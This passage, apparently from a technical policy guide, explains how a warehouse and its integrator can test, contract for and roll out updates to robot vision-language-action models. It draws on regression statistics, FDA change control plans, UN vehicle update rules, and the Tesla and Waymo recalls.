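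A fairly simple remedy is to mix old recordings into each new round of training. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the average rose to 97.2, and keeping only 2 percent of the old recordings was enough to prevent an average loss. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found in simulation that GR00T N1.5 forgot severely without old recordings and hardly at all with a fifth of them, and that a little further training quickly restored lost skills. An integrator that fixes bottle handling by training on bottles alone is therefore taking an avoidable risk, and the contract can require the integrator to include recordings of every other task.

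Old robot recordings may not protect every ability, though. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training only on robot data cut a vision-language model's score on an object-recognition test from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. A score that low probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of general picture-and-question data did not prevent the loss. If the warehouse also wants its VLA to answer questions about what is on a shelf, it has to test that ability separately.

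### Small changes in the scene or the wording

A model can pass a test in a tidy aisle and fail after someone knocks the camera. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO, a common set of simulated household tasks. One of them, π0, succeeded 94.2 percent of the time under the original conditions, 15.8 percent after changes to the camera's viewpoint, and 6.6 percent when the arm started in a different pose. Newer models do better but still have this weakness. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a single change during the task lowered GR00T N1.7's success from 69.3 to 50.0 percent, and moving the target or its destination lowered it the most. These results come from simulation, so the losses in a real warehouse may be larger or smaller. An update could make the arms more sensitive to camera position without affecting their success at the usual position,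 and only a test that moves the camera would reveal this.

The wording of instructions also affects how well a model performs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found that rewording them cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an older VLA, by 38 points. OpenVLA had been fine-tuned on the same ten sentences that its usual test uses. Stronger models lost much less, and further training on reworded instructions almost removed the effect.

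A model may also seem to cope with rewording because it ignores the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced the nouns in the instructions but still scored the original task. This made little difference to the scores of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, so the robots were apparently still handling the original objects. A warehouse that tests only with the usual orders could accept a model that picks the usual item regardless of the order. The test should include orders for a different item on the same shelf.

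The parties also need to name the exact test. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared two tests of sensitivity to wording and found that they disagreed. A clause that requires only "robustness to language" would let the vendor choose whichever test its model does better on.

### Repairing one failure and leaving the rest alone

An integrator may be able to avoid some regressions by changing less of the model. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left π0.5's weights unchanged and trained an add-on about 0.5 percent of the model's size. The add-on intervenes when the model's internal signals resemble those from earlier failures. For each task, they trained it on successful demonstrations and 100 of the robot's own attempts, half of them failures.

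Average success rose from 49.5 to 60.5 percent on four tasks in simulation, and from 41.1 to 57.8 percent on three tasks with a real robot, which attempted each task 30 times. A gain that large over 90 trials is unlikely to be luck, but the results for single tasks are less certain. In bowl stacking, the robot went from 16 successes to 20, which could easily happen by chance. Targeted repair is promising, but the add-on was trained on these tasks, so the warehouse would still need to run the full set of tests to see how it affects the others.

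### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose that every task has the same small chance $p$ of ending in a harmful contact and that the tasks are independent, so that the outcome of one says nothing about the next. The chance of $n$ clean tasks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

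To show that harmful contacts happen less than once in 10,000 tasks, the warehouse needs about 30,000 tasks without a harmful contact. At 500 tasks a day per arm, that takes 60 days on one arm or 15 on four.

Even a good model can fail this test. A model whose true rate is one contact per 100,000 tasks, a tenth of the permitted rate, has only a 74 percent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a contact. The parties could allow one contact. The test would then need about 47,400 tasks, but the same model would pass 92 percent of the time.

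One contact in 10,000 tasks is also a poor standard for a fleet of this size, because it allows two contacts a day. To show fewer than one a year, the warehouse would need about 22 million tasks without a contact, or three years' work by all 40 arms. No trial before release can run that many, so protection against injury has to come mainly from the protective stop, which engineers can test separately.

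Ordinary success rates need fewer tasks, but still more than most people would guess. The usual formula for detecting a fall from 95 to 93 percent is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.93 \times 0.07)}{(0.95-0.93)^2} \approx 1{,}740$$

tasks for each version. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Testing both versions takes one arm about a week. Two points may sound small, but across the fleet they mean 400 more failures a day. Detecting a fall of one point would take about 6,400 tasks per version.

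Researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials on real robots, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). With 50 trials per version, the chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 95 to 93 percent is only about one in ten. If a vendor reports that it "saw no regression" in a test of that size, the warehouse has very little evidence that the update didn't reduce performance.

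All these figures assume independent tasks, but a dusty lens or a batch of damp boxes can affect a whole day's work. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of tasks by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tasks in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 500 tasks a day and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about six, and the comparison needs about 10,400 tasks per version. Spreading the test over several arms, aisles and days reduces the problem. Running both versions side by side also helps, because a bad day then affects both.

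The test tasks must also resemble the real work. If a tenth of the items are bottles, 30,000 tasks without a harmful contact include only 3,000 with bottles, which shows that harmful contacts happen in fewer than one in 1,000 bottle tasks.

If the warehouse tests 20 kinds of item separately, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a method that limits the chance of any error across a set of comparisons between robot models. A cruder solution is to limit each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25 percent, but each test then needs roughly twice as many tasks. The parties should probably choose two or three kinds of item for formal tests and use the other results only to decide what to inspect.

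### Cheaper tests and where they mislead

Simulation is the most obvious way to save testing time, because a computer can run thousands of tasks overnight. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared simulated and real results on five tasks and found that simulation captured the overall trends but not the exact success rates. Simulation is therefore useful for finding out whether a new version performs worse in dim light, but less useful for proving that it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

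Running more simulated trials does not correct errors in the simulator itself. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a simulator for soft objects such as rope, built from real scenes. With 200 simulated starting positions, the margins of error shrank and the agreement with real results became steadier. But a small margin of error does not show whether the simulator models squeezing a bottle correctly.

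Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for such errors by running some cases both in simulation and on the real robot. If the simulator shows 95 percent success over thousands of cases, but real success is six points lower than simulated success in the paired cases, the corrected estimate is 89 percent. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent, though in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to save any. Simulators get friction and contact wrong, among other things, so they may well be too inaccurate for the bottles too.

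The warehouse can also replay recorded camera images to both versions and compare the movements they propose, without moving an arm. The evidence for this method comes mostly from text models. In three examples, Sheng and Lu used measures of how far the two versions differed to pick the most suspicious tenth of the questions, which they sent back to the old model. This caught 27 to 31 percent of the questions that only the old model answered correctly, against about 10 percent for a random choice. In one example, the new model's own confidence was a better guide. Replay can suggest which scenes to try on a real arm, but it isn't enough to approve an update. It also misses errors that build up, because on a real robot a slightly different first movement changes what the camera records next.

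Staging a hazard saves the most trials when the hazard is rare. Suppose someone reaches into an arm's path once in 1,000 tasks, and harmful contact can happen only then. A limit of one contact in 10,000 tasks then allows one contact in ten reaches, and about 30 trials with a dummy hand and no contact are enough to show that the arm meets it. With 300 such trials, the test can support a limit of one in 100,000 tasks. The calculation fails if people reach in more often than estimated, if the model doesn't recognize the dummy as a hand, or if the arm can hurt someone in a way that nobody thought to stage.

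An algorithm can help choose which test conditions to stage. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied object position, table height and camera view in 2,331 real trials, and used the results so far to choose the most informative next trial. This typically needed 20 to 40 percent fewer trials than random testing. But the warehouse can't apply the $3/n$ rule to trials chosen this way, because the rule applies only to trials that represent normal work.

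Sequential testing stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the method of Snyder and colleagues, adapted here to look for a regression, the evidence $X$ starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}}\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{old}}-r_{\text{new}})\bigr)$$

Here, $r$ is 1 if that version succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each result counts. At a 5 percent error rate, the test stops when $X$ reaches 20. If $\xi$ stays at 0.5, eight consecutive pairs in which only the old version succeeds are enough to stop the test.

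Sequential tests reduced the number of trials on real robots by 16 to 25 percent, and by about 45 percent when partly completed tasks earned credit. Partial credit is less suitable for this warehouse than for research, because an arm that carries a heavy box most of the way and drops it would score well. The reduction is also small when the versions perform almost equally well. On one real task, none of the methods had reached a decision after 50 trials per model.

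The parties have to agree on the stopping rule before testing begins. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) shows that repeatedly checking the results of a fixed-size test pushes its error rate above the stated limit, because each check is another chance to draw a wrong conclusion.

Finally, the warehouse can install the new version on a few arms and count their ordinary work as part of the test. This tests the version under real conditions, and four arms complete 30,000 tasks in 15 days. The case for doing this rests mainly on that arithmetic. Because the people working near those arms bear the risk, the version should pass the staged hazard tests first.

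### What to put in the contract

The contract should define success before it sets any percentage. In real table-clearing trials included in *SC3-Eval* (2026), one version of π0.5 scored 94.6 percent for following the instruction, 61.0 percent for lifting objects and 12.6 percent for placing them. A vendor could report any of the three as the model's success rate.

The following tests are an example for the invented warehouse. They would take about a week on four arms.

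| Test | Size | The new version passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A dummy hand or leg enters the arm's path | 300 trials | The model never proposes a movement that would hit it |
| The normal mix of items | 1,470 tasks per version | The results show that success has fallen by less than two points, if at all |
| Bottles and heavy boxes, tested separately | 430 tasks of each per version | Neither test detects a fall |
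| Orders for a different item on the same shelf | 100 tasks | The arm picks the item named in at least 95 |

In the second test, the supplier must show that the new version is nearly as good as the old one. If only a statistically significant fall counted as failure, the supplier could pass by running very few trials. If both versions score 95 percent, the new one has an 80 percent chance of passing with 1,470 tasks per version. The third test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 90 percent, after allowing for the two kinds of item.

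Results close to the limit need their own rule. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested an automatic check by deliberately inserting regressions into robot skills, and found that the check's fixed threshold was unreliable for regressions near the limit. The parties could agree to allow only one repeat, with fresh cases. The number of repeats matters because a version with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck on each try has a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five tries.

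The buyer should keep some of its test cases private. OpenVLA's trouble with reworded instructions shows what can happen when training and testing use the same material. The warehouse could keep several hundred recorded scenes and item layouts that the vendor has never seen. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing new versions of text classifiers, is a useful example. It tests every version on the same fixed set, which it stores with a digital fingerprint so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. In a small pilot covering three updates, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

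If the integrator objects that it can't repair a failure it isn't allowed to see, the warehouse can give it the failed cases and replace them in the test set with new ones of the same kind. With a hosted planner, the test set is never fully private because every test sends its images to the vendor, so the contract has to forbid training on them.

**Change notes and results.** A new version can accept the same inputs and still behave differently. *ECM Contracts* (2026) gives an invented example in which a robot's new grasping software needs a graphics processor that the old software did not. After a failed grasp, the old software tried the same position with more force, while the new software tries another position. An interface check would miss both changes. The vendor's change notes should cover hardware needs, response times, behaviour after a failure, broad changes in the training data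 and known regressions. The vendor should also supply results for each task, including which cases newly fail or newly succeed, and state how many trials were real and how many were simulated.

The warehouse should be able to refuse a version that fails an agreed test or arrives without its notes and results, and keep the old one with its existing support. Vendors can reasonably object that they could end up maintaining a different version for every customer. Limiting refusal to documented failures of agreed tests and setting a time limit on support for the old version would partly address this. If the warehouse refuses an update meant to fix a dangerous arm, any temporary protection has to stay in place. For a hosted planner, the right to refuse is useful only if the old version remains available during the tests and for long enough afterwards to correct a failure. Google gave 16 days' notice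 for ER 1.5, which would barely have covered one round of tests.

When attackers are already using a flaw, a week of testing the security fix may be riskier than an unexpected side effect. Shorter testing is reasonable if the fix doesn't change the model's weights, which the integrator can confirm by comparing their digital fingerprints. The integrator can then run recorded scenes through the old and patched software with the same random settings. The proposed movements should match, apart from tiny rounding differences, and arrive just as quickly. The integrator then checks the protective stop and runs 300 ordinary tasks on one arm. Completing those tasks without a harmful contact would rule out only contacts more frequent than one in 100, so most of the evidence that the fix is safe comes from the matching movements.

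Universal Robots' version 5.25.1 would not have qualified for the shorter path, because it changed force control as well as fixing the security vulnerability. If a fix changes the weights or the way the arms move, the warehouse should either disconnect the vulnerable server from the network or stop the arms, then run the full tests.

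## Agreeing on permitted changes in advance

A week of tests on four arms is reasonable for a retrained model, excessive for a new menu screen, and not enough for an update that lets the arms reach into a new part of the aisle. The warehouse and its integrator can decide before delivery how to treat each kind of change, so they don't have to argue about it while an arm is crushing bottles. Makers of AI medical devices in the United States can do this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they may make without new approval and how they will test each one.

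### What US law allows

A medical device manufacturer must normally apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, removes that step for changes that follow a plan FDA has approved. The section, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, covers medical devices in general, not only those with AI.

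Its main condition is that the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get an unfinished device approved by promising to improve it later. The warehouse should likewise accept the arms only if they pass the agreed tests at delivery, whatever updates the integrator has promised.

The section also offers a way to prevent gradual decline. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not a version changed under the plan. A robot contract needs a similar rule. If each new model may be two percentage points worse than the last, five updates could lower the success rate by ten points, or 2,000 more failures a day, even though each passed its test. The integrator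 should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the one the warehouse accepted at delivery.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The current version (August 2025) recommends the same three, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes. In the 2024 text, FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, support for another camera model, and better performance for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make the change, and whether every site will get the same version. All changes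 must keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- **Data:** how the manufacturer will collect new cases, determine the right answer for each, and keep the test cases away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining.
- **Evaluation:** the tests and pass marks, including comparisons with both the original and the latest version. If the software controls hardware, the tests must cover the effect on the hardware.
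- **Update procedure:** how the new version will reach devices, what users will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it afterwards.

If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A robot contract could add this condition to its limit of one repeat.

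The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. In the warehouse, a gentler grip and a faster carrying speed might each pass their own tests, but an arm with both could drop a bottle as it turns.

The guidance is not binding, but FDA says that departing from an approved plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which are grounds for seizing it or seeking a court order. A manufacturer will usually have to apply again to change the plan itself.

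### A permitted change to Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, by Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describes the first update under that plan.

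Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. An integrator could similarly keep the old model for heavy boxes and use the new one for bottles, but it would then have to maintain both and test the switch between them.

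The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as version 1 for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it that the software correctly clears). IMVARIA also had to show that neither figure was more than ten percentage points worse than before. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was a fall of 1.2 points, well within the ten-point limit, so version 2 passed.

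The published figures imply that the two versions disagreed on ten patients. Version 2 was right on eight and version 1 on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The test is therefore good evidence that the update did no great harm but weak evidence that it helped. IMVARIA had also used these 300 patients to validate version 1, so they are not an independent sample.

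A robot buyer can copy this procedure but should not copy the ten-point margin. The warehouse can use a narrower one because its arms complete more tasks in an hour than IMVARIA had patients.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention research in which a version of Fibresolve predicted deaths among patients with various lung diseases. IMVARIA would almost certainly have to apply to FDA again to sell Fibresolve for that purpose, because FDA authorised it to help diagnose one disease, and predicting death would be a different intended use.

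In one of the hypothetical examples in FDA's guidance, hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to offer that prediction, because the plan didn't include this change or a way to test it.

An unplanned ability is harder to deal with in a robot than in the alarm. The alarm's manufacturer can leave the prediction switched off, but a robot arm that has learned to reach around a crate may do so whether or not anyone advertises it. A robot contract should therefore set its limits by what the arm does rather than by the vendor's stated purpose for the update.

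In another example, the plan allows retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer can't determine the right answers in the way the protocol requires and uses another method, so it has to apply again even though the plan listed the change. An integrator would be in the same position if it tested a new grip in simulation when the contract required tests on real robot arms.

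### How widely manufacturers use plans, and whether they help

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7 percent) that the FDA authorised in 2024 had plans setting out permitted changes. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The devices' public summaries often leave out important details. For example, only 77 of the 168 gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity. A hospital that wants to know what a manufacturer may change should ask for the plan itself, as should a robot buyer.

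These figures measure adoption of the plans, but they don't show whether plans make devices safer. To find that out, researchers would need to compare recalls and injuries for similar devices with and without plans. Even that comparison could mislead, because a manufacturer with a plan may update more often, which creates more chances for new faults but also removes old ones sooner. Devices with plans also tend to be newer, so they have had less time to be recalled. In addition, many incident reports don't show whether the AI was involved.

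Experience with plans also comes mostly from models that do much less than a VLA. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported in April that FDA had not authorised any generative AI medical device. Fibresolve answers one yes-or-no question about a scan, and recorded cases can test that more thoroughly than the long series of movements a VLA produces.

A plan can cover only the changes that someone thought of in advance. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices in the EU, notes that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee the changes they will need. This is less of a problem if the plan describes kinds of change rather than specific changes. The warehouse could have predicted that some item would require retraining without knowing that it would be clear plastic bottles.

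### Three lists for the warehouse

The lists below are examples for the invented warehouse and don't come from any law or published contract. Suppose the arms' existing safety assessment covers loads up to 12 kilograms, speeds up to one metre a second and a marked work area.

The vendor or integrator may make these changes after five working days' notice:

- repairs to the surrounding software that leave the model's weights unchanged
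- new screens, reports or logs
- a lower speed limit that the parties tried out before delivery

A change is permitted only if the digital fingerprint of the weights stays the same and, on 1,000 recorded scenes, the model's proposed movements match the old ones and arrive at most 10 milliseconds later. Software repairs must also pass the rest of the shorter test for security fixes. Urgent security repairs that pass these checks can be installed without the five days' notice.

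These changes need the warehouse's own tests and its written consent:

- any retraining or fine-tuning of the VLA
- a new base model
- a new kind of item that the existing gripper can hold
- a different model of camera in the same position

Here the robot and its tasks must stay the same, and the arms must stay within the assessed load, speed and work area. The new version must pass all 300 hazard trials, and its success rate must not be two or more points below that of either the last version or the one accepted at delivery.

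These changes need a new safety assessment before the arms work near people:

- a new gripper, a longer arm or a heavier load
- a higher speed or a larger work area
- a new task, such as handing items to a person
- any change to the protective stop or its scanner, or a decision to rely on the model for protection

A change belongs on this list if it exceeds any one limit in the existing assessment. A load of 13 kilograms would require a new assessment even if the arms had carried it perfectly in every trial. The law may also require a new assessment in other cases. If the parties disagree about which list a change belongs on, they should use the stricter list until they agree.

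A version that fails the hazard trials does not belong on any list, and the warehouse should reject it.

The limit on movement is hard to check because a retrained VLA may output any movement that the joints allow. The robot's controller therefore has to enforce the limit, and the tests should record the model's outputs as well as the arm's movements. Suppose the old version output a movement outside the work area twice in 1,470 tasks and the new version did so 40 times. Even if the controller blocked every one, the parties should find out why the number rose before they approve the update.

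If the integrator uses another AI model to grade videos of the tests, the plan should describe how people will check the grades. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a judge selected. In the warehouse, people could watch every recorded failure and a random sample of the successes.

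Allowing a new base model is more permissive than FDA's approach, which favours a few specific changes. It is acceptable here only because the warehouse can test the updated model and refuse it. FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to opt out of an update, but does not say that manufacturers must let them.

Finally, the contract should require both parties to agree to any change to the lists. Otherwise, the integrator could move retraining to the first list by publishing new terms of service.

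### Who can hold the plan for a robot

The comparison with medical devices is imperfect because IMVARIA decides what Fibresolve is for, trains it, tests it and delivers the updates, whereas NVIDIA trains GR00T for many kinds of robot and may not know that the warehouse exists. NVIDIA can't describe a planned change to the arms' grip on bottles or assess how that change would affect people in the aisle. A vendor with a thousand customers also can't delay a release until each has finished testing.

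The warehouse also has no equivalent of FDA, which reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, may ask for revisions, and can authorise the device without the plan if problems remain. In a private contract, the integrator will probably write the first draft of the plan, and looser limits will save it money. The warehouse could pay an independent engineer to review the plan. It also needs a remedy it can use without going to court, such as the right to return to the previous version at the integrator's expense if an update violates the plan.

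The integrator can solve much of the first problem by holding the plan itself. It knows the robot, the site and the tasks, and it carries out the fine-tuning. It needs the vendor to give notice before the weights change, provide the change notes, and keep the old version available until testing ends. The vendor can do all of this without knowing anything about the warehouse. An integrator with 20 similar customers can also spread much of the cost across them by retraining and running the general tests once, then repeating only the site-specific tests for each customer.

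This works well for downloaded weights but less well for a hosted planner, which the vendor may withdraw before testing ends. The plan should therefore name a substitute that the integrator has tested, or describe how the arms can work without a planner.

Some vendors will refuse even to promise notice of changes. In that case, the integrator can send the same hundred recorded scenes to the hosted planner every morning and compare the replies with earlier ones, allowing for normal variation. A sudden shift would be reason to halt the arms that depend on the planner and retest it, though it would not show what the vendor had changed.

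## Delivering updates safely to a fleet

A version that has passed its tests still has to be installed on 40 arms. On any given night, some are working, some are charging and one may be away for repair. An installation can fail halfway or leave two arms in the same aisle running different models. Carmakers face the same problems on a much larger scale with over-the-air updates, which change a vehicle's software through a network without a workshop visit. European rules control how carmakers prepare and install these updates, while US law mainly applies when the software turns out to be dangerous.

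### How UN Regulation 156 handles an update

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the UN commission that writes vehicle rules for these countries, sets extra conditions for vehicles that can receive software updates, including farm tractors.

The manufacturer first needs a software update management system, which is a set of written procedures for preparing, sending and recording updates. The authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.

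A carmaker that wants to change its steering software must identify which cars should get the update, confirm that the new software fits their existing hardware and software, and look for other systems that depend on the steering. It must then decide whether the update affects anything the authority approved, and record its reasoning. If the update affects something approved, the carmaker needs an extended or new approval before release. Otherwise, it can send the update without asking, and the authority can inspect the reasoning later.

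An identifier called the RXSWIN reflects that decision, where X stands for the number of the UN regulation that covers the system. In an example from UL, a testing and certification company, the identifier for steering starts with 79, the number of the steering regulation, and ends with the manufacturer's own number for the software. The identifier has to change when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore run slightly different software, if the difference is a small repair that didn't affect the approved characteristics. The details are still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a proposed clarification of which approvals need an identifier under a later version of the regulation.

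For the same reason, a robot needs two identifiers. One would name the safety assessment that covers the arm and would change only when the assessment does. The other would be a digital fingerprint of the exact software and weights, so it would change with every update.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer must protect the update package against tampering, and the car must reject invalid updates. Before an over-the-air installation starts, the user must be able to find out what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take, which functions will be unavailable and how to install it safely. The car must have enough power to finish the installation and to recover if it fails. If installing the update while the car is moving might be unsafe, the car must prevent anyone from driving it until the installation ends. An update that needs skilled work afterwards, such as recalibrating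 a sensor, can go ahead only with a qualified person present or in control of the process.

If the installation fails, the car must either return to its previous software or enter a safe state. UL's summary mentions only the first option, but the safe state matters for robots because an arm that can't restore its old model can still park and stay parked. Afterwards, the user must be told whether the update worked.

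Regulation 156 doesn't require manufacturers to issue updates, and it sets no deadline for them. It also doesn't require the user's consent or a gradual release. A buyer who copied it into a contract would get a careful procedure for delivering updates, but the vendor would still decide which updates to deliver, if any.

### Regulation 155, ISO 24089 and China

Regulation 155 requires a similar audited system for cybersecurity, which has to cover risks from suppliers. Its list of threats includes forged updates, stolen signing keys, attacks that block the update server to prevent urgent repairs, and tampering with software before the update process begins. The last threat is the most worrying for a foundation model, because a robot will accept poisoned weights if the integrator unknowingly signs them.

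On its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to Regulation 156. ISO 24089 describes an update campaign, in which the manufacturer plans, carries out and closes the distribution of one update to a defined group of vehicles. An integrator could run each robot update the same way, keeping the campaign open until every robot arm in the group had a known result.

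In China, a February 2025 notice requires carmakers to file an over-the-air update with the government before sending it, and to get permission first if the update changes the main technical parameters of an approved model. A binding standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to newly approved models since January 2026 and covers much the same subjects as Regulation 156.

### Tesla's recall over the air

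The United States has no approval step of this kind, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. But a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify the owners and repair the defect free of charge. This is a recall even if the repair is a software update delivered remotely.

Tesla filed such a recall on 12 December 2023 for Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The recall followed discussions with NHTSA, according to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In its filing, quoted in NHTSA's *Investigation*, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to keep drivers more attentive.

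By the end of June 2024, the update had repaired 1,917,593 of 2,031,220 cars, or 94.4 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the figure at 98.8 percent by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a workshop visit usually have lower repair rates. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that about a quarter of recalled vehicles go unrepaired. That average includes old cars whose owners are hard to trace, so the delivery method explains only part of the gap.

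Even with over-the-air delivery, more than 113,000 cars had not received the repair after six months. At the same rate, two of the warehouse's 40 arms would still be running the old model.

It was also unclear whether the update worked once installed, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. When NHTSA tested cars with the camera obscured, the driver warnings began no differently after the update than before. Auto Dealer Today adds that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. Tesla had also released related updates outside the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the remedy failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash, but the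 camera test is stronger evidence of a problem. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry.

A second Tesla case had a better outcome. Some 2023 cars could lose power steering because of a weakness in a circuit board, and Tesla began sending a software remedy in October 2023, 16 months before it filed the recall. 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 because complaints had fallen noticeably after the update. The agency will keep monitoring the results.

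NHTSA could count complaints about the steering fault before and after the repair. The Autopilot problem was how drivers behaved, which is harder to count. The warehouse's contract should therefore specify, before each repair is released, how to measure whether it worked. For the bottles, the measure could be the number crushed per 10,000 handled in the four weeks after the last arm gets the new model. The arms also should not have a menu setting that quietly undoes a safety repair.

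### Waymo's operating limits

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can stop driving wherever its software is unreliable, which Tesla can't easily do with its customers' cars. Waymo relied heavily on this ability in its 2026 recalls.

| Problem | Operating limit | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | No driving at times and places with a raised flood risk, from 20 April | In development when Waymo filed the recall in May |
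| Entering freeway construction zones | Restrictions on freeway driving, from 19 May | 16 to 29 June |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, from mid-November | None as of 30 November |
| Losing track of an officer's hand signals | None reported | Complete on 6 November, before Waymo filed the recall |

The flood case shows how fast a limit can take effect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April. Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, and decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy but told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final one. Under the warehouse's deadlines, closing an aisle to the arms also counts as temporary protection, and the repair is still due.

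The freeway cases are less encouraging. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its operations to deal better with closures, then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and this time changed the software. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 30 July that the Bay Area would follow within days.

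Waymo cars had 11 more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None involved a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and the recall now covers all 4,488 vehicles.

The June repair may have helped. The fleet had grown, and without the number of freeway miles driven before and after the repair, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether incidents became rarer. But evidently neither the April measures nor the June software covered the whole problem. A robot integrator could make the same mistake by training only on clear bottles under the lights of one aisle. After a restriction, the integrator should return arms to work one aisle at a time and keep monitoring them after the release is complete.

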